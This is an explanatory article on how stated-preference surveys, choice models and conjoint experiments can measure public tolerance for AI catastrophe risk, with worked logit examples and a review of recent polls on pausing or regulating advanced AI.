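# Surveys of public preferences over AI risk tradeoffs, and whether they can guide deployment decisions

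## Why surveys are used to value risks that have no market

A stated preference survey measures what people value by asking them to choose between options that a researcher describes. Economists developed the method for things that nobody sells separately, such as clean air, an unspoiled coastline or a slightly smaller chance of dying in an accident. Critics have long doubted the answers, and in 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) drew up rules for collecting them. Researchers have recently begun to use the method for artificial intelligence, asking how much money or technical progress people would give up for a lower chance of catastrophe.

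Companies and regulators decide how much risk to accept whether or not anyone surveys the public. A company that trains or releases a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) necessarily accepts some chance of serious harm, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Older industries often have numerical limits for such risks. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public may not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and the regulator regards anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

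AI developers mostly set their own risk limits. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable but requires them to fix the criteria in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, late 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. No company documented how it had arrived at its risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. The scores cover only what companies put in writing, so some may have consulted people without recording it.

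### Why prices and past behaviour do not help

For ordinary dangers, analysts can often use revealed preference, a valuation inferred from what people do, instead of a survey. Dangerous jobs are the standard example. If two jobs differ only in their risk, the extra pay in the riskier one shows how much more workers require to take it. Labour-market studies by the economist W. Kip Viscusi and others put that premium at about $61 a year for an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, according to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*.

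No such comparison exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A worker can refuse a dangerous job, but nobody can buy a private reduction in the chance that terrorists use an AI system to build a biological weapon, or that developers lose control of a system. A safety measure that lowers the chance lowers it for everyone, including people who paid nothing, so a seller has no way to charge for it. People who subscribe to a chatbot reveal that the service is worth the fee to them, but not how much catastrophe risk they would tolerate, because a single subscription has practically no effect on that risk.

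Koessler and colleagues explain why regulators' other ways of setting an acceptable level of risk are also hard to apply to AI. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, but those limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. AI's potential benefits may also have no close equivalent in other industries. A few regulators have instead carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, most notably in shipping, where they used company revenues to estimate benefits. Revenues would miss much of what people hope for from AI, such as fundamental scientific advances, and any cost-benefit analysis still needs a value for the catastrophe that a safety measure might prevent.

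An economist can use theory to calculate the value of reducing a risk that has no market. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much an imaginary benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction by AI. To reduce an immediate 10% risk to zero, the planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption. The result depends heavily on what the economist assumes about the planner's preferences. At higher values of one parameter, the planner would either refuse to build the technology or give up almost all consumption to be safe. The calculation shows what follows from a given set of preferences, but it cannot establish whether real people have those preferences.

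When a risk has no market price, the remaining way to value it is to ask people. Legitimacy is another reason to ask, since most of the people who would bear the harm are outside the company that makes the decision. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are better placed than companies to set limits on risks of this kind, and note that public consultation can be part of the process. A survey is one possible form of consultation, and a company could commission one as easily as a regulator could.

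### An older dispute over acceptable risk

Half a century ago, researchers were already debating whether to assess the acceptable risk of technologies such as nuclear power, pesticides and air travel by observing people's behavior or by asking them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society reaches acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its costs through trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can infer the acceptable level of risk from the historical record. Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, then estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person for a handful of common activities.

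He drew three tentative conclusions. The public appeared to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that brought the same benefit. Acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for judging whether other risks were acceptable.

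Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. When they subtracted from miners' pay the roughly $2.00 an hour that compensated for the work itself, the cubic relationship became nearly a straight line. They found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones, although the involuntary curve rested on only three data points. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

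Otway and Cohen also raised a more basic objection, which applies to any inference from behaviour. People act on the risks they believe they are running, often with poor information, but accident statistics record the actual risks. A high death rate in an activity may therefore reflect ignorance of the risk rather than acceptance of it.

In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who repeated the study with nearly the same wording in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), describe how it worked. Some participants rated benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. Each gave the lowest item a score of 10 and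 scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky received a 20. All of them then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if it was not, how many times safer or riskier the item could be. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk. In the repeat study, people who rated risks gave motor vehicles a 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, which implies an acceptable level of 6.3.

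In the 1978 survey, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right, and 10% that it could be riskier. This was a problem for Starr's method, which took existing risks as evidence of what people accept. The survey did loosely agree with his method that people accept somewhat more risk from activities they consider more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later surveys also supported this link. Starr had singled out voluntariness as the other factor that mattered, but survey respondents also seemed to care about familiarity, control, fairness, the state of knowledge and the potential for catastrophe.

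The repeat study also gives some reason for caution about surveys. In 2013, 75 Americans recruited online ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the 1978 participants had (a rank correlation of 0.83). But acceptable risk was no longer linked to benefit, as the two correlations were slightly negative and neither was distinguishable from zero. Handguns received the highest risk score, yet respondents on average considered the present level of risk from them roughly acceptable. The samples were small and came from different populations, and many of the risks had fallen between the two studies, so the results are not strictly comparable. Even so, people's rankings of risks seem more stable than their judgments of how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator needs those judgments to set a limit.

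Another problem with the 1978 questions is that the instructions mentioned that extra safety comes at a price but gave no figure. Someone could ask for cars eight times safer without having to consider what that would cost. Economists try to address this problem in their surveys.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay for a change, such as a reduction in risk. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take to go without it. The two can differ greatly, because income limits what a person can pay but not the compensation they might demand, and some people would refuse any sum. Which measure is appropriate depends on who holds the rights to begin with. If developers are free to impose a risk, the natural question is what the public would pay to be rid of it. If the public is entitled to be free of the risk,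 the question is what compensation people would require before a developer could go ahead. Researchers who choose either wording are therefore taking a position on who holds those rights, even if they don't intend to.

For risks of death, economists usually convert survey answers into a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The VSL is therefore $10 million, which is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000. By the same arithmetic, the $61 wage premium implies a VSL of $6.1 million.

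A VSL of $10 million summarises how people trade money against small changes in their own risk. It does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million, or that a rescue service should stop searching for a lost sailor once it has spent that much.

### One question in four formats

Researchers can ask the public about AI risk in several formats, which yield different kinds of information. For example, they could ask about a hypothetical rule that would delay the most powerful AI systems to make a catastrophe less likely.

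An opinion poll would ask whether people support the rule or agree with a general statement about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll of US voters in which 70% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Respondents didn't have to pay anything to agree, so someone who would pay $5 a year for this purpose and someone who would pay $5,000 would give the same answer.

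In a contingent valuation survey, researchers ask people what they would pay for a described change, or whether they would vote for it at a given cost. For AI risk, the question might be: "The rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. It would cost your household $200 a year. Would you vote for it?" The researchers randomly vary the cost across respondents. If 65% vote yes at $50, 50% at $200 and 30% at $600, the median willingness to pay is $200 a year.

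In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between risk packages. A risk package is one option in the survey, described by its risks together with its benefits, costs and delays. Each of these features is an attribute. One such choice might look like this, with invented figures:

| Attribute | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
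| New medical treatments from AI | On the current schedule | Three years later |
| Cost to your household | Nothing | $200 a year |

The respondent picks A or B, then sees another pair in which the researcher has changed the figures according to a plan. The researcher uses many such choices to estimate a tradeoff rate, which is how much of one attribute people would give up for one unit of another, for instance how many years of delay they would accept for each percentage-point reduction in risk.

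A conjoint experiment, as political scientists use the term, can look identical to the respondent and differs mainly in the analysis. Political scientists usually report how each attribute level changes the share of choices. They might find that people pick a package 15 percentage points more often when its risk is 1 in 100 than when it is 2 in 100. This would show that the risk matters to people, but researchers would need to do further work to express how much it matters in dollars or years.

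In all these formats, the description of the catastrophe deserves as much care as the price. Slovic and colleagues found that experts' judgments of risk track expected deaths per year. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths fairly well too, but their judgments of risk also reflect catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. If a package lists only a number of deaths, respondents may each fill in the rest differently.

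### Three tests of an answer

Any of these surveys will produce a number. To judge whether it measures what the researcher intended, economists distinguish three kinds of validity.

A questionnaire has content validity if it describes the right choice completely and in terms that respondents understand and believe. A survey about AI could lack content validity if half the respondents took "catastrophe" to mean mass unemployment and the other half took it to mean extinction.

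Construct validity is how well survey answers match what theory predicts. For example, people should pay more to remove a large risk than a small one, and fewer should vote for a rule as its cost rises. A researcher can check this within a single survey.

Criterion validity is how well survey answers agree with an outside standard, usually real choices. If people say they would pay $20 for a product, the researcher can offer it to them at $20 and count the buyers. Nobody can run that test for the risk of an AI catastrophe, because that risk has no market, which is also why it has no price. Evidence has to come from cases where researchers can compare survey answers with real choices, and its relevance to AI is a matter of judgment.

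How demanding these tests should be depends on the decision the survey is meant to inform. A government that wants to know whether most people would accept some delay in exchange for a noticeably lower risk could tolerate an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three. But if it wants to write a maximum annual probability of catastrophe into a developer's licence, an error of that size could reverse the decision to allow a release.

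## How choices between risk packages become tradeoff rates

A person's choice between two packages puts a limit on what they would give up but does not reveal the exact amount. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* uses data from a 1987 Dutch survey in which people chose between pairs of train journeys. One respondent could travel for two and a half hours at €10.90, or for about 20 minutes less at €14.50. Both journeys were equally comfortable and required no change of trains. The respondent took the slower train, so they presumably valued saving an hour of travel at less than about €11.

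Further questions can narrow the range, and each person in this survey received up to 16 of them. But people don't always answer consistently, and they may care about things the researcher left out. Economists therefore treat each choice as partly predictable and partly random.

### The random utility model

Researchers usually turn choices into tradeoff rates with the random utility model. The economist Daniel McFadden, who worked out a practical version, recalls in Access Magazine that the idea drew on earlier work in psychology. Utility is a score for how much a person likes a package, and the model assumes people pick the package with the higher score. Part of the score is a weighted sum of the attributes in the survey. The rest is an error term, which covers everything the researcher cannot observe, such as a respondent's private reasons or a lapse of attention.

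Consider an invented survey in which packages differ only in the chance of an AI catastrophe and in how long people must wait for AI's benefits. Suppose that respondents' choices follow this equation:

utility = −0.4 × risk (in percentage points) − 0.04 × delay (in years) + error

Package A has a 5% risk and no delay, and Package B has a 0.5% risk and a 10-year delay. Leaving out the error term, A's score is −0.4 × 5, or −2.0. B's score is −0.2 for its risk plus −0.4 for its delay, or −0.6, which is 1.4 higher than A's.

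A respondent will still pick A if the errors happen to favour A by more than 1.4. To work out how often that happens, the researcher has to assume something about the errors. The logit model, the most common version, assumes that they are independent of one another and all follow the same distribution (a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail). The difference between two such errors has a convenient mathematical form, and it leads to a short formula. If *a* and *b* are the scores of the two packages without their errors, then:

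chance of choosing B = exp(*b*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. For package B, exp(−0.6) is 0.549, and for package A, exp(−2.0) is 0.135. Dividing 0.549 by the sum of the two gives 0.80, so the model predicts that 80% of respondents choose B. With three or more packages, the bottom of the fraction has one term for each package.

The tradeoff rate is the delay that would cancel out the benefit of a one-point cut in risk. The cut adds 0.4 to utility and each year of delay removes 0.04, so the rate is 0.4 divided by 0.04, or 10 years of delay per percentage point. To get a value in money, researchers include a cost attribute and divide by its weight instead, as *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) did. If cost had a weight of −0.002 per dollar a year in the invented survey, willingness to pay for a one-point cut would be $200 a year.

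The weights mean little on their own because utility has no natural unit. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that choices reveal each weight only in combination with the scale of the errors. If respondents had the same preferences but their errors were half as large, the estimated weights would double to −0.8 and −0.08. The model would then predict that 94% choose B, but the tradeoff rate would still be 10 years. The share of people who choose a package therefore depends on both what they value and how consistently they answer, while taking the ratio of the weights removes the effect of consistency.

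### Estimating the weights

In a real survey, the researcher has to infer the weights from the choices, and one pair of packages is not enough to do this. If 80% of respondents choose B over A, weights of −0.4 and −0.04 fit the result, but so do weights of −0.53 and −0.10, which imply a rate of only 5.3 years per percentage point.

A different pair can separate the two possibilities. Package C has a 2% risk and no delay, and package D has a 1% risk and a 20-year delay. The model predicts that 40% choose D under the original weights and 19% under the alternative weights. Surveys need many such pairs, in which risk and delay vary separately. If every reduction in risk came with a proportional increase in delay, researchers could not separate the two effects.

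Six attributes with four levels each produce 4,096 possible packages, far more than anyone could evaluate. Researchers therefore use experimental design theory to select a smaller set from which they can still estimate each attribute's effect separately (Brauner, 2026, *From Prompts to Preferences*). Brauner's survey software allows at most six attributes because respondents' fatigue rises sharply beyond that number.

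A computer then searches for the weights that best explain all the answers. For any trial set of weights, the logit formula gives the probability of each answer that respondents gave. The program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the weights until the total is as high as possible, which is called maximum likelihood. In *Discrete choice models*, a model of travel between Toronto and Montreal in 1989 needed only six rounds of adjustment. Dividing its time weights by its cost weight gave a value of 23 Canadian dollars for an hour of travel by train and 37 for an hour by plane.

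Respondents' own characteristics, such as age, are the same for both packages, so they cancel out when the model compares the two scores. To find out whether older people accept more delay, the researcher has to let the weight on delay vary with age.

Dividing one estimate by another can also magnify uncertainty. Suppose the risk weight in the invented survey were known to be −0.4, but the delay weight could be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.06. The tradeoff rate could then be anywhere from about 7 to 20 years per percentage point. This tends to happen when the attribute in the denominator has little influence on choices, because its weight is then close to zero.

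### What the assumptions do to the result

The invented equation weights every percentage point of risk equally, so a cut from 5% to 4% has the same value as a cut from 1% to zero. It also weights every year of delay equally. At 10 years per point, the equation implies that people would accept up to 45 years of delay for package B's 4.5-point cut. If the longest delay in the survey was 10 years, none of the responses support the figure of 45.

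A different curve could fit the same answers. People might instead respond to proportional changes, so that halving the risk has the same value whether it starts at 4% or at 0.04%. The researcher can set the weight on the logarithm of risk so that this model also predicts that 80% would choose package B. But the model then implies that people would accept about 4 years of delay per percentage point of risk removed when the risk is 5%, and about 39 years when it is 0.5%. It also implies that they would accept any delay to eliminate the risk entirely. To choose between the curves, a researcher needs to include several risk levels in the survey, and can then estimate a separate weight for each level instead of assuming a straight line.

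A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one attribute can make up for any loss on another. Someone who would reject every package with a risk above 1%, whatever its benefits, has no tradeoff rate between risk and delay above that level, but the model will still calculate one. If half of all respondents always chose the safer package, B, and the other half split 60 to 40 in its favour, 80% would still choose B.

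When someone always chooses the safer package, the choices alone don't show why. The person might refuse extra risk however long the delay, or might accept it to avoid a delay somewhat longer than any the survey offered. Brauner notes that some respondents may also focus on one or two prominent attributes and ignore the rest. Their answers would then reflect how they simplified the table, and they might weigh the delay if they had to live with it.

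The assumption that errors are independent leads to wrong predictions when packages resemble each other. Suppose the researcher adds a third package that is identical to B, except that a different agency enforces the delay. If nobody cares which agency enforces it, the 80% who preferred B should divide between the two versions and the other 20% should stay with A. The logit formula instead gives A only 11% and each version of B about 44%, because it keeps the ratio between A and B fixed whatever other packages are available. This property is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wise and Hausman (1978) called it unrealistic in many situations and proposed a model with correlated errors and varied tastes.

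Most surveys about risk avoid this problem by offering two packages at a time. But errors can still be related across one person's answers. Someone who distrusts all promises about AI safety will bring that distrust to every question, so eight answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of eight people. A researcher who ignores this will report a margin of error that is too small.

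The basic model also gives everyone the same weights, which can hide a serious division of opinion. Suppose 60% of people would accept 2 years of delay per percentage point and 40% would accept 22 years. The average is 10 years, as before. But the 60% would accept only 9 years of delay for B's 4.5-point cut, and B requires 10. A government that relied on the average would conclude that the public strongly favours B, although most people prefer A.

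### Letting people differ

Mixed logit lets weights differ from person to person. It treats each person's weights as draws from a distribution, and the researcher estimates that distribution's average and spread. To predict the share of people who will choose a package, the researcher simulates many sets of weights, applies the logit formula to each and averages the results. If the model holds each person's weights constant across their answers, it also accounts for much of the correlation between those answers.

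McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000) that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. Mixed logit also relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because people who care a lot about risk will tend to switch between low-risk packages.

But the theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution to use, and the choice can affect the result. A normal distribution includes both positive and negative values, so it may imply that some people want a higher chance of catastrophe. A log-normal distribution rules that out, but its long tail can produce implausible averages. The theorem also assumes that preferences are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a package never causes a jump in how people rank it. Someone who always puts lower risk first, and considers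 delay only to break ties, violates this assumption. Mixed logit is therefore better at representing differences in tradeoff rates than a refusal to trade at all.

A latent class model is a version of mixed logit that divides people into a few groups, each with its own weights. The researcher estimates the groups from patterns in the choices instead of assigning people to them in advance.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. On average, respondents favoured AI systems that offered privacy, fairness and transparency, but that average describes nearly half the sample poorly. The latent class analysis found four groups, and the largest, with 47% of participants, had no specific preference for any of the 11 ethical principles except responsibility.

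Weights near zero are hard to interpret, though, because they can come from people who don't care about the attributes or from people who click through the survey without reading. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses an argument that much of the apparent variation in taste is actually variation in how randomly people choose, and develops a model that allows for both. Some survey protocols also measure random answering directly and correct for it.

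### Trading one risk against another

Every example so far has measured risk reduction in years or money. Viscusi, Magat and Huber developed an alternative that measures it against another risk. In *Pricing Environmental Health Risks* (1991), they measured how people value a lower risk of chronic bronchitis in terms of the risk of dying in a car accident. They call this a risk-risk tradeoff. They also measured a risk-dollar tradeoff for the same disease.

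Their computer program gave each respondent a series of paired comparisons tailored to find that person's tradeoff rate. Suppose, for example, that someone must choose between two towns, and the second has 30 fewer cases of chronic bronchitis a year per 100,000 residents but more road deaths. The program varies the number of extra road deaths until the respondent finds the towns equally attractive. If that happens at 10 extra deaths, this person regards a risk of bronchitis as a third as bad as an equal risk of a fatal road accident. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, preventing one case of bronchitis would be worth about $3.3 million.

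The main advantage of asking respondents to choose between risks is that they never have to put a price on health. Some people would pay more for their health if they had more money, but a choice between two risks does not depend directly on what they can afford. It may also feel more natural to people who object to putting safety and money on the same scale.

Respondents now have to understand two small probabilities instead of one. They also have to be willing to accept more of one harm in exchange for less of another, which some may find just as objectionable as accepting money. The result only compares the two risks, so to turn it into dollars, the researcher needs a value for the second risk from another source, and any error in that value will carry over. Such surveys could also be far from nationally representative. In a related report that Viscusi and Magat (1991) wrote for the US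 Environmental Protection Agency, the 783 adults surveyed came from a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina.

For AI, a researcher could ask how much extra risk of a severe pandemic people would accept for a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe. The answer might help a government divide a safety budget between the two risks, but not decide how large the budget should be or how many years of delay to impose. Converting the answer to dollars would also be less reliable than in the bronchitis study, because the value of a statistical life comes from small changes in individual risk and may not apply to very large disasters.

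However, delay can also be a risk, because people may die if a slower release postpones a medical treatment that would have saved them. If the invented survey described the delay in expected deaths, it would become a risk-risk study, but the researcher would first have to estimate how many deaths a year of delay would cause.

### Average effects are a different measure

Political scientists often begin analyzing a conjoint experiment with the marginal mean, the share of packages with a particular attribute level that respondents choose, averaged over the packages' other attributes. If respondents choose 68% of the packages with low risk, the marginal mean for low risk is 0.68.

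Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE) in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, holding the other attributes fixed and then averaging over their combinations. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate the AMCE from marginal means. In a standard experiment that varies the attributes independently, it is the difference between the marginal means of the two levels.

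Because the survey assigns attribute levels at random, a researcher can estimate the AMCE by comparing averages, without assuming a logit formula or any particular distribution of tastes. But the AMCE depends on which other packages the survey included, and de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai argue that researchers have often overlooked this.

The invented equation shows how much difference it can make. Suppose each package in a survey randomly combines a delay of zero or 10 years with one of two risk levels. The table compares a survey whose higher risk level is 5% with one whose higher risk level is 20%, assuming people's preferences are the same in both.

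| | Risk of 0.5% or 5% | Risk of 0.5% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AMCE of the lower risk | 35.5 points | 50.0 points |
| AMCE of having no delay | 7.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Years of delay per percentage point, if calculated from the AMCEs | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Years of delay per percentage point, from the weights | 10 | 10 |

Delay has a smaller effect in the second survey because the larger difference in risk determines most of the choices. The ratio of the AMCEs would be close to the correct tradeoff rate in the first survey but off by a factor of two in the second.

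In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between hiring systems. Involving a human in the decision made job seekers 27.2 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% made them 28.5 points more likely to choose it. The difference between these two effects was too small to distinguish from zero.

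Wang and colleagues caution that comparisons between these effects are not marginal rates of substitution, the economists' term for tradeoff rates. The comparisons therefore don't show that job seekers would accept 20 points more error in return for a human decision. One reason is that the effects are averages over different people. Those who care most about a human decision may not be those who care most about errors, so few individuals might accept the exchange.

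Some surveys don't specify how much of each thing is being traded. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that prioritised safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that prioritised innovation. This shows which priority people preferred, but the 12 points can't be converted into a tradeoff rate because the proposals didn't specify how much safer AI would become or how much innovation would suffer.

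### The dispute over what a majority prefers

A positive AMCE does not show that most people prefer the attribute, though it is easily misread that way. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, even when every respondent answers rationally.

This can happen when a minority cares much more about an attribute than the majority does. In another invented survey, each package has a low or high risk and a release date for a new AI system, either now or in 10 years. Suppose 60% of respondents choose the package with the lower risk and, when the risks are equal, prefer release now. The other 40% want a delay above all else and consider risk only when the release dates are the same.

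For the 60%, the release date matters only when both packages have the same risk, which happens half the time. Changing a package from delayed to immediate release makes them 25 percentage points more likely to choose it on average. The 40% decide by date first, so the same change makes them 50 points less likely to choose it. The AMCE of immediate release is therefore 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50, or −5 points. It is negative even though 60% of the public prefers immediate release, other things being equal, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the public wants a delay.

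Defenders of the AMCE accept that it combines the direction and strength of people's preferences, but consider this useful. Real candidates and policies differ in many ways at once, so an attribute that most people mildly prefer may rarely affect their votes. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if the candidates were otherwise identical, but handedness would decide almost no elections. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, and a campaign would learn more from that than from knowing that most voters share the preference.

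They also point out that the AMCE has an exact political meaning, which is the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's vote share in elections where the candidates vary as they did in the survey. In the release example, choosing immediate release would lower support for a randomly drawn package by 5 points on average. The package would not necessarily lose, since the drop may not take its support below 50%.

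*Why AMCE Misleads When Studying Preferences in Forced‑Choice Conjoint Experiments* summarises a 2023 paper in which Flavien Ganter takes a position closer to the critics. Ganter argues that the AMCE is suited to studying how attributes affect a selection but generally does not identify what people prefer. Abramson and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a way to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of respondents who prefer an attribute. *How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments* describes another approach, which estimates a separate effect for each respondent, although these estimates are imprecise when each person gives only a handful of answers.

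The defenders' argument seems strongest for elections, where vote share matters in itself and candidates vary widely. It is less persuasive for AI decisions, where a regulator usually chooses among a few specific options. To find out whether most people would accept one of them, a researcher can show every respondent the same two packages and count the answers. A mixed logit model can extend the result to packages not in the survey by estimating how many people have a tradeoff rate high enough to prefer each one. But that estimate relies on the distribution of tastes the researcher assumed, which is the kind of assumption the AMCE was designed to avoid.

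## What surveys about AI have asked and found

Most polls about AI risk ask what people think but not what they would give up. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one such poll for the polling centre AP-NORC. Besides the finding in the title, about eight in ten US adults thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Other pollsters have made people choose between policies, and a few researchers have attached numbers to the choices.

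### Choices between policies

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters. Most of the survey's policy questions offered two options, and three of them compared approaches to the most advanced AI systems. Mandatory standards would require companies to take safety and security measures, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control. A temporary ban would prohibit systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Under the third approach, no regulation, users would be responsible for any illegal activity.

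| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when standards were available. Most voters who chose the ban over no regulation seem to have considered it second best to standards.

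The three results are also numerically consistent. Among voters who gave an answer, the ban beat no regulation by 3.7 to 1, and standards beat the ban by 3.1 to 1. A simple logit model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that standards would beat no regulation by about 11.6 to 1, or 92% to 8%. The actual split was 91% to 9%. The match could be partly luck, because only about 80 people chose no regulation over standards. The totals also don't show whether each individual was consistent. But as a group, the voters answered much as they would if they had a stable ranking of the three policies.

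The survey found a similar shift on local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards and other rules.

It may look as if a third of the ban's supporters had changed their minds about it, but they need not have. Consider a voter who likes a regulated data centre best, no data centre second and an unregulated data centre least. This voter picks the ban when the alternative is unregulated and picks the data centre when it is regulated. The following groups, none of which ever changes its ranking, would produce exactly the totals in the survey:

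| Share of voters | Ban or unregulated data centre? | Ban or regulated data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Ban | Ban |
| 19% | Ban | Regulated data centre |
| 21% | Unregulated data centre | Regulated data centre |
| 7% | Not sure | Regulated data centre |
| 15% | Not sure | Not sure |

This shows that a 19-point fall is no evidence of unstable preferences, though it does not prove that preferences were stable, since other combinations would give the same totals. A rise would have been harder to explain, because improving the alternative to a ban should not make the ban more popular.

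The simple logit model does worse on data centres than on the three general policies. It predicts that a regulated data centre would beat an unregulated one by 77% to 23% among voters who gave an answer, but the actual split was 92% to 8%. This is probably because the two data centres differ only in their rules. Voters who worry about noise or electricity prices may prefer a ban to either one, but those worries don't affect their choice between the two. The model doesn't account for this because it treats the errors as independent.

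The 19 points also don't measure how much voters value protection from catastrophe. The rules for the regulated data centre included transparency requirements and job protections such as worker retraining, and some voters may have switched because of those.

Support was highest for statements presented without an alternative. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Yet only 21% preferred the temporary ban to mandatory standards, even though the ban would also hold back development until someone had shown it was safe. A voter could consistently give both answers, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But people can also agree with a statement because it sounds better than doing nothing, then prefer a milder policy when offered one.

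Pollsters can therefore influence the headline a lot by choosing which alternatives to offer. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* says that the organisation educates policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and that it has a sister organisation for advocacy. That is a reason for caution about its polls, although the institute published both the results that made a ban look unpopular and those that made it look popular.

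Two other US polls from September 2026 show how much a middle option matters. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, in which 48% said AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the potential benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Someone who would most like to slow AI down could be part of both results if they would rather pause it than continue at full speed.

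The Politico question mentioned risks and benefits, but not how long the pause would last, how much safer it would make people or which benefits they would lose. Respondents also rated the risk in words rather than numbers, and 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, so at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk and still did not choose a pause. They may have thought that a pause would not work, or that the benefits were worth the risk. They may also have understood "moderate" very differently, since it could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a thousand to another.

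Answers depended partly on politics. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported a pause and 28% wanted to continue. Among Donald Trump's voters, 44% supported a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Some of the support for a pause may reflect the news at the time, since Landymore notes that the poll came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown.

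### Labels without amounts

A conjoint experiment can separate the influence of several features of a policy, which a single forced choice cannot do. *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (Ehret, 2022) was an early example, covering Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. It varied the economic consequences and ethical features of AI systems. Both affected whether people wanted to restrict or prohibit a system, and their relative influence varied by country.

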